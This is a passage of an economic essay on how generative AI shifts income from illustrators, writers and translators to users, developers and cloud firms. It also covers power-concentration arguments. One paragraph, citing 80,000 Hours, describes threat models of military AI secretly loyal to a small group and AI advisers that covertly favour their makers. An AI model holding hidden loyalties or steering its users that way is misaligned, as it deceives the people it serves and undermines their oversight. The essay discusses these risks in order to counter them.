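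If the platform does nothing, most creators turn to AI, and buyers lose interest as the site fills with similar pictures. Chaimanowong finds that the platform can encourage more high-value human-made work, and raise its own profit, by sharing some revenue with certain creators, without needing to detect AI. The two models don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the market. Together they suggest that a payment for old data does little to keep people working, but a bonus for scarce new work might.

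### The case against payment

The money for creators has to come from developers or their customers, depending on how much competition developers face. In the opening example, an AI picture cost $2 to make. If competing developers had to give creators 30% of their revenue, the price would rise to about $2.86, and clients would pay the extra 86 cents, which creators would share. A single developer already charging the $30 limit couldn't raise its price without losing clients to illustrators, so the creators' $9 would come out of its profit. A revenue share raises the most money where developers have the most market power, and very little where competition keeps AI prices low.

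Paying creators could also make it harder for new developers to enter the market. If the licenses for a model cost €50 million, an established company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with €100 million would spend half. If a new law charged only for future training, the established company could also keep using models it had already trained without paying. Fewer entrants would mean less pressure on prices, and the remaining developers could recover the cost from customers.

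A levy on revenue is easier on newcomers. At 1.5%, the large company would pay €150 million and the start-up €1.5 million. This may help explain why Mistral, which is much smaller than its American rivals, proposed one. Exempting small companies would help them further, though it could encourage some to stay just below the limit.

*EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI*, from the US think tank CEPA, supports paying creators but recommends that independent authorities monitor the payments, which could otherwise be a significant hurdle for start-ups. It also suggests reserving a fair share for niche creators, so that the money doesn't all go to stars.

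ITIF, another US think tank, opposes any mandatory payment in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). It argues that no technology can identify the owners of hundreds of billions of words and pay each one in proportion to what their work contributed. That is a strong objection to paying by influence, but a weaker one to a levy, which doesn't require measuring anyone's contribution. A levy still needs a rule for dividing the money, and any simple rule will pay some people too much and others too little.

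European users could lose access to some AI models, as well as money. The European Parliament wants to keep models that don't comply with EU copyright law off the EU market, even if developers trained them elsewhere. A developer might not offer its model there if complying cost more than its European sales were worth. A low levy with legal protection for developers would make that less likely, but creators would receive very little money for giving up their right to refuse the use of their work.

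## What users gain and what AI companies earn

The money available to share with creators depends on how much AI companies and their customers gain. Company accounts show part of these gains, but users' gains are harder to measure because most people pay nothing for AI. When a free chatbot saves someone an hour, the benefit barely appears in economic statistics.

### What users would want for giving up AI

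Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI whether they would hypothetically give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. The surveys covered 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

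The answers measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product for a set time. This payment equals the person's consumer surplus because it is net of the price they pay. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription who wants $50 to go without AI for a month values that month of use at $70, since they would also save the $20.

Nobody had to name their own smallest payment. The researchers estimated the spread from how many people refused each offer, using this curve:

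share who refuse an offer of $p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^b)

Here m is the median, the payment that half of users would refuse, and b sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean is the area under the curve between $0 and $500. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40, so b is about 0.41. The curve gives these approximate shares.

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would refuse |
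|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $500 | 17% |

To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users. A separate survey had found that 56% of US adults used generative AI, or about 115 million of those aged 18 to 64:

115 million × $124.50 × 12 months = about $172 billion a year.

The same calculation for July 2025, with 99 million users and a mean of $98, gives $116 billion. Higher value per user accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase, additional users for $19 billion, and the two combined for the rest. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of that growth came from new users.

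### Problems with the total

A minority of users accounts for most of the value. If every user valued AI at the median of $11.40, the total would be about $16 billion rather than $172 billion. Based on the curve, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 to give it up account for more than 90% of the $172 billion.

The total therefore depends heavily on the people at the top, for whom the survey provides the least information. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 to the mean, almost half of it. If they wanted $1,000 on average, the mean would be $184.50 and the total about $255 billion. But the curve may also overstate the value at the top, because it puts their share at 17% instead of 12%.

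Most of this value may have little to do with creative work. In the survey, 54% of users said they used AI for writing, which includes editing and translation, and 36% for images, video or other media. After accounting for other differences between users, such as how often they used AI, the researchers found that technical help, practical guidance and looking up information were associated with a significantly higher value, but writing and media were not.

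The survey also asked people to give up AI while everyone else kept it. In the earlier example, a tool that doubled output cut illustrators' earnings from $1,000 to $800 a month once all ten had adopted it. An illustrator who then gave it up alone would earn about $400, and so would want about $400 a month in compensation. The survey would record a gain for all ten, even though the tool had left each of them $200 a month worse off. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, so this could affect the survey's results, but nobody has estimated by how much.

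The $172 billion also leaves out the losses of people whose work AI replaced. A copywriter who lost clients to ChatGPT and now uses it every day would count only as a gain. The median user's surplus is about $137 a year, which would offset little of the loss for a British illustrator who has lost £2,500 in commissions.

People may also answer differently when no money changes hands, and those who join online survey panels may be keener on AI than most people. Both problems probably affect every survey in the series, so the growth in the total is more reliable than the total itself. Other omissions could make the total too low. Respondents may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and customer service, and they may want more money to give up AI for a year than for twelve separate months.

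### Why revenue and surplus can't be compared directly

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $100 billion by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the figure at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

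The two companies' $105 billion in revenue is worldwide, while the $183 billion surplus covers only users in the United States, so the ratio of 57 cents in revenue to each dollar of surplus is only a rough comparison. The United States accounted for almost two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026).

The two figures also cover different customers. The survey asked individuals what AI was worth to them, but businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. About $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and $789 million came from subscriptions. The $183 billion excludes what a publisher saves when it generates a cover instead of paying an illustrator $1,000.

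Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compare surplus with consumer revenue. They put worldwide consumer revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025, and US revenue can't exceed that. By the July 2025 surplus estimate, American users therefore gained at least $8 for every dollar they paid. The $14.2 billion is a rough figure because it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published halfway through that year.

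Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes an earlier estimate from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. It put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue at the same four companies. Both comparisons suggest that users get most of the value, but they don't show how much developers keep, because revenue has to cover costs. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% refers to profits, and OpenAI and Anthropic made no profit in 2025.

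### Revenue, losses and share prices

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Anthropic grew faster in 2026 and came close to breaking even. The table draws on that account, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 figures come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙). Adjusted results leave out some costs, mainly employees' pay in shares.

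| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | – |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | – | −$10.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | worse than −$8 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | about +$2.5 billion |

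In the third quarter, the two companies together took in about $27 billion and lost about $8 billion on the adjusted measure, so investors were paying for part of what users received.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes became more valuable as the company's value rose. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

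Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Subtracting the cloud companies' fees, assuming they stayed at the 2025 rate, would reduce Anthropic's first-half revenue to about $15 billion.

Employees also gain. In the first half of 2026, share-based pay and charitable donations of about $2.3 billion accounted for the difference between Anthropic's operating loss and its adjusted profit. Nolan reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If at least half of the $2.3 billion was pay, it averaged more than $200,000 per employee over the six months.

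Investors have gained far more, on paper. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. At the opening price, investors who bought in the offering had gained about $28 billion in a day. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

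Such prices make sense only if developers eventually keep much of the value they create. A 5% return on $2 trillion would require $100 billion in profit a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

The public may share in these gains. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds, which many Americans hold in 401(k) workplace retirement accounts, could soon own Anthropic shares. Savers would gain in proportion to their savings, so a freelancer without a retirement account would get nothing from the shares.

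### What goes to cloud firms and chip makers

Much of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that supply computing power. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, about 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the first half of 2025, computing and infrastructure had cost the company about twice its revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

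Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Reuters calculated, as cited in 龙, that Amazon and Google received about $351 million in 2025 for distributing $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar. The table is based on the assumption that this fee still applied in mid-2026 and that computing costs were the same for marketplace and direct sales.

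| A dollar spent on Anthropic's models | Bought directly | Bought through a cloud marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace fee | – | 16 cents |
| Computing | 48 cents | 48 cents |
| Left for everything else | 52 cents | 36 cents |

If the same cloud company sells the model and runs it, it receives 64 cents but must buy chips and electricity. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit when its value rises. Amazon has invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). OpenAI relied even more on one supplier, with close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 going to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company.

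Suppliers have already secured much of their future income. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's computing contracts, 70% of which it can't cancel. The non-cancellable part is about $441 billion, or six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some of the contracts run for up to a decade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at about $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at least $269 billion of the company's spending will go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

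Cloud firms pass much of the money on to their suppliers. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data center, Tully reports. Some chip suppliers also earn interest. Rijo, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and whose interest accumulates instead of coming due in cash. At 9%, interest on the full $42 billion would be about $3.8 billion in the first year.

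The suppliers are taking risks too. A speaker at a Milken Institute conference (2026) put this year's investment in AI at around $1 trillion and said that earning a return on it would take $5 trillion in revenue. You and Bye cite estimates that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Chip makers are paid when they sell the chips, but data center owners lose money if demand falls short.

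### What keeps prices down

Rival developers keep prices down. The average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell by about 41% between March and autumn 2026, as described earlier. Some of that drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, so customers who always use the newest model may save little. OpenAI made what The Straits Times called "aggressive price cuts", and its revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

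Price cuts did not keep OpenAI growing for long. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was running almost 20% below the company's projections.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge even when their own models are better. Suppose the best generator makes a picture worth $120 to a client, and an open-weight model makes one worth $110 that costs the client $2. The client gains $108 from the second picture, so the developer of the better model can charge at most $12. If its only rival were the illustrator, it could charge $30.

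Customers can also leave easily. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, and two of them each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with the computing bills the company must pay whatever its customers do. Those bills could push prices down further in a slump, because a developer that has already paid for its computers earns more by selling their time cheaply than by leaving them idle.

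Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user could easily replace one AI tool with another. In the March 2026 survey, 81% had used ChatGPT in the past month, 55% Gemini and 19% Claude, and the average person used 2.6 products. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than others did, and valuations did not differ significantly by tool.

### What could raise the developers' share

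The market has few large sellers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion is 53% to 60% of the estimated $175–200 billion market, and part of the rest is sales by companies that build on their models. By You and Bye's count, every other company that mainly develops AI models had less than $1 billion in annualized revenue. The main exception is Google, which the count leaves out because it has other businesses. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's large revenue despite Claude's small share of consumers shows how different the consumer and business markets are.

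The curve from the Stanford survey gives a rough idea of how much a single seller could earn from American users if all free and rival AI disappeared.

| Single seller's monthly price | Users who would pay | Seller's yearly revenue | Users' remaining gain | Value lost because people stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 115 million | – | $172 billion | – |
| $20 | 51 million | $12 billion | $157 billion | $3 billion |
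| $100 | 34 million | $40 billion | $119 billion | $13 billion |

Even at $100 a month, the seller would take less than a quarter of the value, because it would charge heavy users no more than anyone else. Charging by usage would let it take more from the people who value AI most. Real revenue would probably be lower than in the table, since people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

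Competition would weaken if one developer got far enough ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. If one developer succeeded first, free models might no longer be good enough to hold its prices down. But cheaper competitors could catch up by copying its methods, as they have so far.

Customers could become locked in as they build more of their work around one model. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year at the time of its filing, up from 950 in September 2025. A company that has connected a model to its files, tested it and trained its staff to use it would have to redo some of that work to switch, even if changing the model itself is easy. Individuals may likewise find it hard to leave an assistant that remembers years of their conversations.

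Control of distribution may help cloud companies more than AI developers. Amazon and Google handled 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. 龙 reports that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models. If they controlled access to most business customers, they could ask for more than 16 cents. Google would be well placed either way, because it owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and distributes its models, while competing with it through Gemini.

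## From lost income to concentrated power

So far, writers, photographers and translators have lost income, while much of the measured gain has gone to very many buyers and users. Some researchers fear that the same process, extended to most work, could lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over the economy or the state and others cannot check its power. The argument has four premises.

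1. What happened to creative workers will happen to most work.
2. The income they lose will go to the few who own AI models and computing power.
3. People whose work nobody needs lose bargaining power with employers and governments.
4. Competition, taxes, law and free access to AI will not make up for that loss.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These numbers only illustrate how the premises combine, since each premise can also be partly true. For example, AI might replace half of all work, or workers might lose only some of their bargaining power.

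### Three accounts of how power could concentrate

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to function. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may matter more than voting, boycotts and strikes, and that people underrate it because it has never been absent.

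As AI takes over people's work, companies and governments depend on them less, even if nobody plans this. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply falls behind its rivals, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. People might stay well off through shares or state benefits while gradually losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

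Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a source of influence alongside the economy and the state. They think human creators might survive mainly in niche markets or by directing work that AI carries out. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists make more elaborate work and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the countries around them. On this view, an illustrator on Pixiv who loses a third of their new bookmarks has lost some influence over what other people see, even if they never earned money from their art.

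*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes, often neglect their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do most paid work would remove the financial reason, and its developers would become "the new rentiers", collecting a fee on nearly all economic activity. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it.

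*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes three ways power could become concentrated, which could reinforce each other. A small group could seize power, for example with military AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. And AI advisers that subtly favor their makers could make it harder for everyone else to see what is happening and organize against it. The danger grows if AI starts to automate AI research, since one developer might then pull far ahead.

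| | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with power | Possibly no person at all | Companies and states that control AI | A handful of people |
| Main cause | Institutions stop depending on people | Owners of AI lose their reason to invest in people | Seizures of power, extreme wealth and control over information |
| Does anyone have to plan it? | No | No | Some routes are deliberate |
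| Proposed response | Measure human influence and protect it | Prevent disasters, spread AI widely, strengthen democracy | Share access, audit models for hidden loyalties, require transparency |

None of the three treats the outcome it describes as certain. Drago and Laine reject the idea that theirs is inevitable, and 80,000 Hours calls its economic routes "quite speculative". Kulveit and colleagues are the most pessimistic about remedies, writing that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

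Creative markets are a useful test of the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Drago and Laine, because both begin with people losing work. They are almost no help in judging the risk of a coup, because a group that controlled enough military AI could seize power even if no one had lost work.

### Whether other work will follow

Predicting that other work will follow creative work requires knowing how much of the loss in creative work AI caused. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in US creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought similarly severe and prolonged job losses, and there is no general recession now.

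Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Together they account for roughly four-fifths of the decline, and both losses have explanations other than AI. Hollywood companies have merged, production has moved abroad, and viewers have turned to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades.

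Politano points out these other causes and says it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. Media companies also say little about their use of AI, because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. Politano thinks the clearest evidence of AI's effect is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. The move to social media could also explain that pattern, because online videos compete more directly with television than with concerts. It is harder to blame social media for the decline in graphic design, where employment had been fairly stable and designers sell mostly to businesses.

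Makridis found less damage. The study ranked artistic occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with, then compared the more exposed ones with the rest after late 2022. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, with most estimates close to zero and some slightly positive. Employment grew more slowly in some estimates but not in others, and hours changed more clearly than pay.

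Both findings can be true. Politano counts everyone who works in an industry, including a studio's accountants and drivers. Makridis compares occupations within the arts, so it would miss any harm AI did to all of them equally. The ranking also covers language models, so it may miss much of what image and video generators can do. And average pay can hold up while the lowest-paid jobs disappear, as happened with writing and coding jobs on one freelance platform.

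The case that AI replaced people is therefore strongest for freelance writing, generic pictures and routine translation, and much weaker for Hollywood. Those three markets had features that many jobs lack: clients bought the work in small, separate pieces, and they could usually tell quickly whether the result was good enough or, as with many translations, were willing to risk mistakes. People have kept more of the work where someone must answer for errors, as in hospital interpreting.

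Replacing a freelancer also took almost no reorganization. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. If they are right about the pace of change, creative freelancing is a poor guide to how fast other jobs will change, because it lacked most of the obstacles that slow change in a hospital or a bank.

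Some of those obstacles are shrinking. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. But Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and then replace people further up, until at most the top executives remain. They add that regulation, unions, cautious managers and a lack of competition could slow this down. Translation partly fits their account, since AI now translates the simple texts that beginners used to learn on. Freelance writing fits it less well, because a strong record did not protect experienced writers on Upwork.

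People may also leave a field before AI can do all of its work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Students avoid a profession they expect to shrink, and schools close their programs, as the Middlebury Institute is doing for translators. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives clients another reason to use AI.

Forecasts don't settle how far this will go. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The questions sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

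### Where the lost income goes

So far, the evidence does not support the idea that the lost income goes to a few owners of models and computing power. Buyers got more stock images at the same price, clients paid less for translation, and American users valued AI at far more than they paid for it. OpenAI is still losing money, and cloud firms and chip makers collect much of what customers spend. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $105 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

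In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) compare AI companies to extractive institutions, which concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. They also accuse the companies of rent-seeking, which means profiting by shaping rules in their own favor instead of creating value. This description fits how developers got their data, since most creators received nothing, but it fits what happened next less well, because competition has passed much of the benefit on to users.

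Users might not keep that benefit after human suppliers leave. In the opening example, illustrators who would work for $60 kept a single developer from charging more than $30 a picture. Once they were gone, the developer could charge up to $120. In practice, people could return to the trade, but they would need time to train.

Suppose that training takes three years and costs $40,000 a year in lost earnings, and that a new illustrator sells 200 pictures a year for ten years. To recover the $120,000, they must add $60 to the price of each picture and charge $120. The developer could then charge up to $90 without losing the client. It could also cut its price back to $30 as soon as the newcomers finished training, and people who expected this would not start training. A single developer could therefore keep its price far above $30 for years. This danger disappears if several developers offer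 equally good models, and shrinks if a free model is nearly as good.

Competition among developers doesn't guarantee that the income stays with workers, however. If a publisher saves $1,000 on a cover, readers may get a cheaper book or the publisher's shareholders may get a larger profit. Workers have received around 60% of US economic output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI reduced that share to 40%, workers would lose 20 cents of wages for every dollar the economy produces. That money would go to owners of some kind, and ownership is distributed far less equally than the ability to work. Drago and Laine expect the owners who gain to include landlords and energy companies.

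Consumer surplus also gives people little power. The median American user would accept $11.40 to give up AI for a month, but they can't spend that benefit on a lawyer or a political campaign, and may lose it if the company changes its prices or terms. Profits are easier to turn into influence. If AI one day created $5 trillion of value a year and a few developers kept 2% of it, they would share $100 billion a year. Users could receive almost all the value and still have less say over AI than the companies that make it.

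### What Hollywood's unions won

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of their members. Union contracts are one place to look for evidence of whether this has happened. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and both groups negotiated new contracts with the studios in 2026.

Members of the Writers Guild of America approved their new contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the protections from 2023. Studios must tell writers if material they hand over came from AI, and they can't force writers to use AI tools. The union also wanted payment when studios license scripts for AI training. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios refused and agreed only to notify the union and discuss the matter. They remain free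 to license the scripts. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes such licensing as now "slightly more onerous".

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified its contract on June 4. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports new limits on "synthetic performers", characters that are made entirely with generative AI and do not copy a particular actor. One contract term refers to whether such a character adds "significant additional value" to a film, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). That phrase is open to dispute because a studio could count lower costs as value.

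The table compares the two contracts, with pay increases compounded. The writers' figure is calculated from the yearly increases that the WGA lists for most minimum rates.

| | Writers | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favor | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Increase in minimum pay over the contract | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| Main new term on AI | Notice when studios license scripts for training | More limits on synthetic performers |
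| Payment for training | None | Not among the reported terms |

Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that about 19% of eligible actors voted and that a strike never seemed likely. In October, SAG-AFTRA members also approved new four-year contracts for television animation, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

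The unions did better than one would expect if AI had already destroyed their leverage. Both won raises and kept their earlier protections in an industry that had lost nearly a third of its jobs. Studios still need actors on set and writers in the room. The writers did worst on the licensing of old scripts, the one issue where the studios did not need them. Studios usually own the scripts they commission and can license them without the writer's consent.

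Minimum pay also helps only the people whom studios still hire, and the unions can raise pay rates more easily than they can make studios pay for more hours of work. If a workforce shrinks by a third while its pay rates rise by 10.9%, its total pay falls by about 26%.

Hollywood contracts usually last three years. The studios proposed a fourth, and SAG-AFTRA agreed only after the studios "made it worthwhile to members", according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). The longer contract protects writers and actors from worse terms if AI improves quickly. But they must also wait until 2030 for their next regular chance to strike for better terms, and studios may need them less by then.

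### Creators without a union contract

Most of the freelance illustrators, translators and copywriters who lost work have no such contract. In the United States, antitrust law generally stops self-employed people from agreeing on prices, so they can't simply copy the writers' union. They have had to rely on courts and legislatures.

Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion for pirated books is evidence that people can have bargaining power without being needed. No single book mattered to Anthropic's models, but authors could threaten a trial with potential damages in the billions. That leverage came from copyright law and applied only to piracy.

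Legal victories don't always restore income either. Politano recalls that Metallica and the American record industry beat the file-sharing service Napster in court and forced it into bankruptcy. But piracy continued, the price of recorded music collapsed, and a month's access to nearly all human-made music now costs roughly what one album did in 2000. Musicians made up some of the loss by giving more concerts, with recordings serving as advertising, but illustrators and subtitlers have no obvious equivalent.

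Politicians listen to creators: the European Parliament has asked for them to have stronger rights over the use of their work in AI training, and India's government has proposed compulsory royalties. Neither proposal is law. Four years after ChatGPT's release, creators have won public support and a large settlement, but not a general right to payment.

Drago and Laine's two reasons for powerful organizations to care about people help explain this. Developers have little financial reason to pay any one creator, but elected politicians still want creators' votes. All three accounts raise the concern that votes will matter less if governments stop needing their citizens for anything else. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all economic and military work.

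Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI companies are far from supplying shares like these. If OpenAI and Anthropic together made $100 billion a year in profit, a 21% tax would raise $21 billion, or about 0.4% of the roughly $5 trillion the US government collects each year.

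### What oil states suggest about the future

Outcomes in oil states vary more than the word "curse" implies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's argument that credible threats of revolt pushed some autocrats to spend on welfare.

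Citizens can therefore keep some leverage even when the state doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, who could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and drones to defeat it. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same concern.

Drago and Laine cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand avoided this. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its public fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic. But oil never replaced judges, tax officials or soldiers, as AI might, and the protection democracy gives may depend on people still holding those jobs.

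### Whether anything can make up for lost leverage

A public fund like Norway's could give people an income that didn't depend on their work, and Senator Sanders's bill has a similar aim. But AI companies are not yet valuable enough to support everyone. Anthropic's value on its first day of trading and OpenAI's latest valuation total about $3.25 trillion. If the US government owned every share, it would hold less than $10,000 per American. To match Norway's fund per person, the companies would have to be worth about 30 times as much, and by then they would be far better able to resist the tax.

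Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people depend on the state, giving it economic leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens an income could fall behind countries that didn't.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They depend on state pensions and pay relatively little tax on wages, yet governments are reluctant to cut pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. But workers also defend pensions, since they expect to need them, and governments still depend on workers. Nobody knows whether voters could protect their benefits in a country where few people had paid work.

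Competition between developers makes AI cheaper, but it does not bring back the commissions that creative workers have lost. Competition is more useful against the seizures of power that 80,000 Hours describes, because one company can't easily control AI while it has strong rivals.

Free access also helps unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this could make people's abilities more equal. Drago and Laine want to spread AI further, so that ordinary people can do more with it and eventually control it directly. A person can earn more with AI only if they have something to sell that others can't generate just as easily. A small company in Nairobi that can now bid for foreign work has gained a great deal, while a copywriter whose clients use the same chatbot has not. Free access can also end if it depends on a company's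 generosity. Open-weight models reduce that risk, but running the largest ones takes expensive computers.

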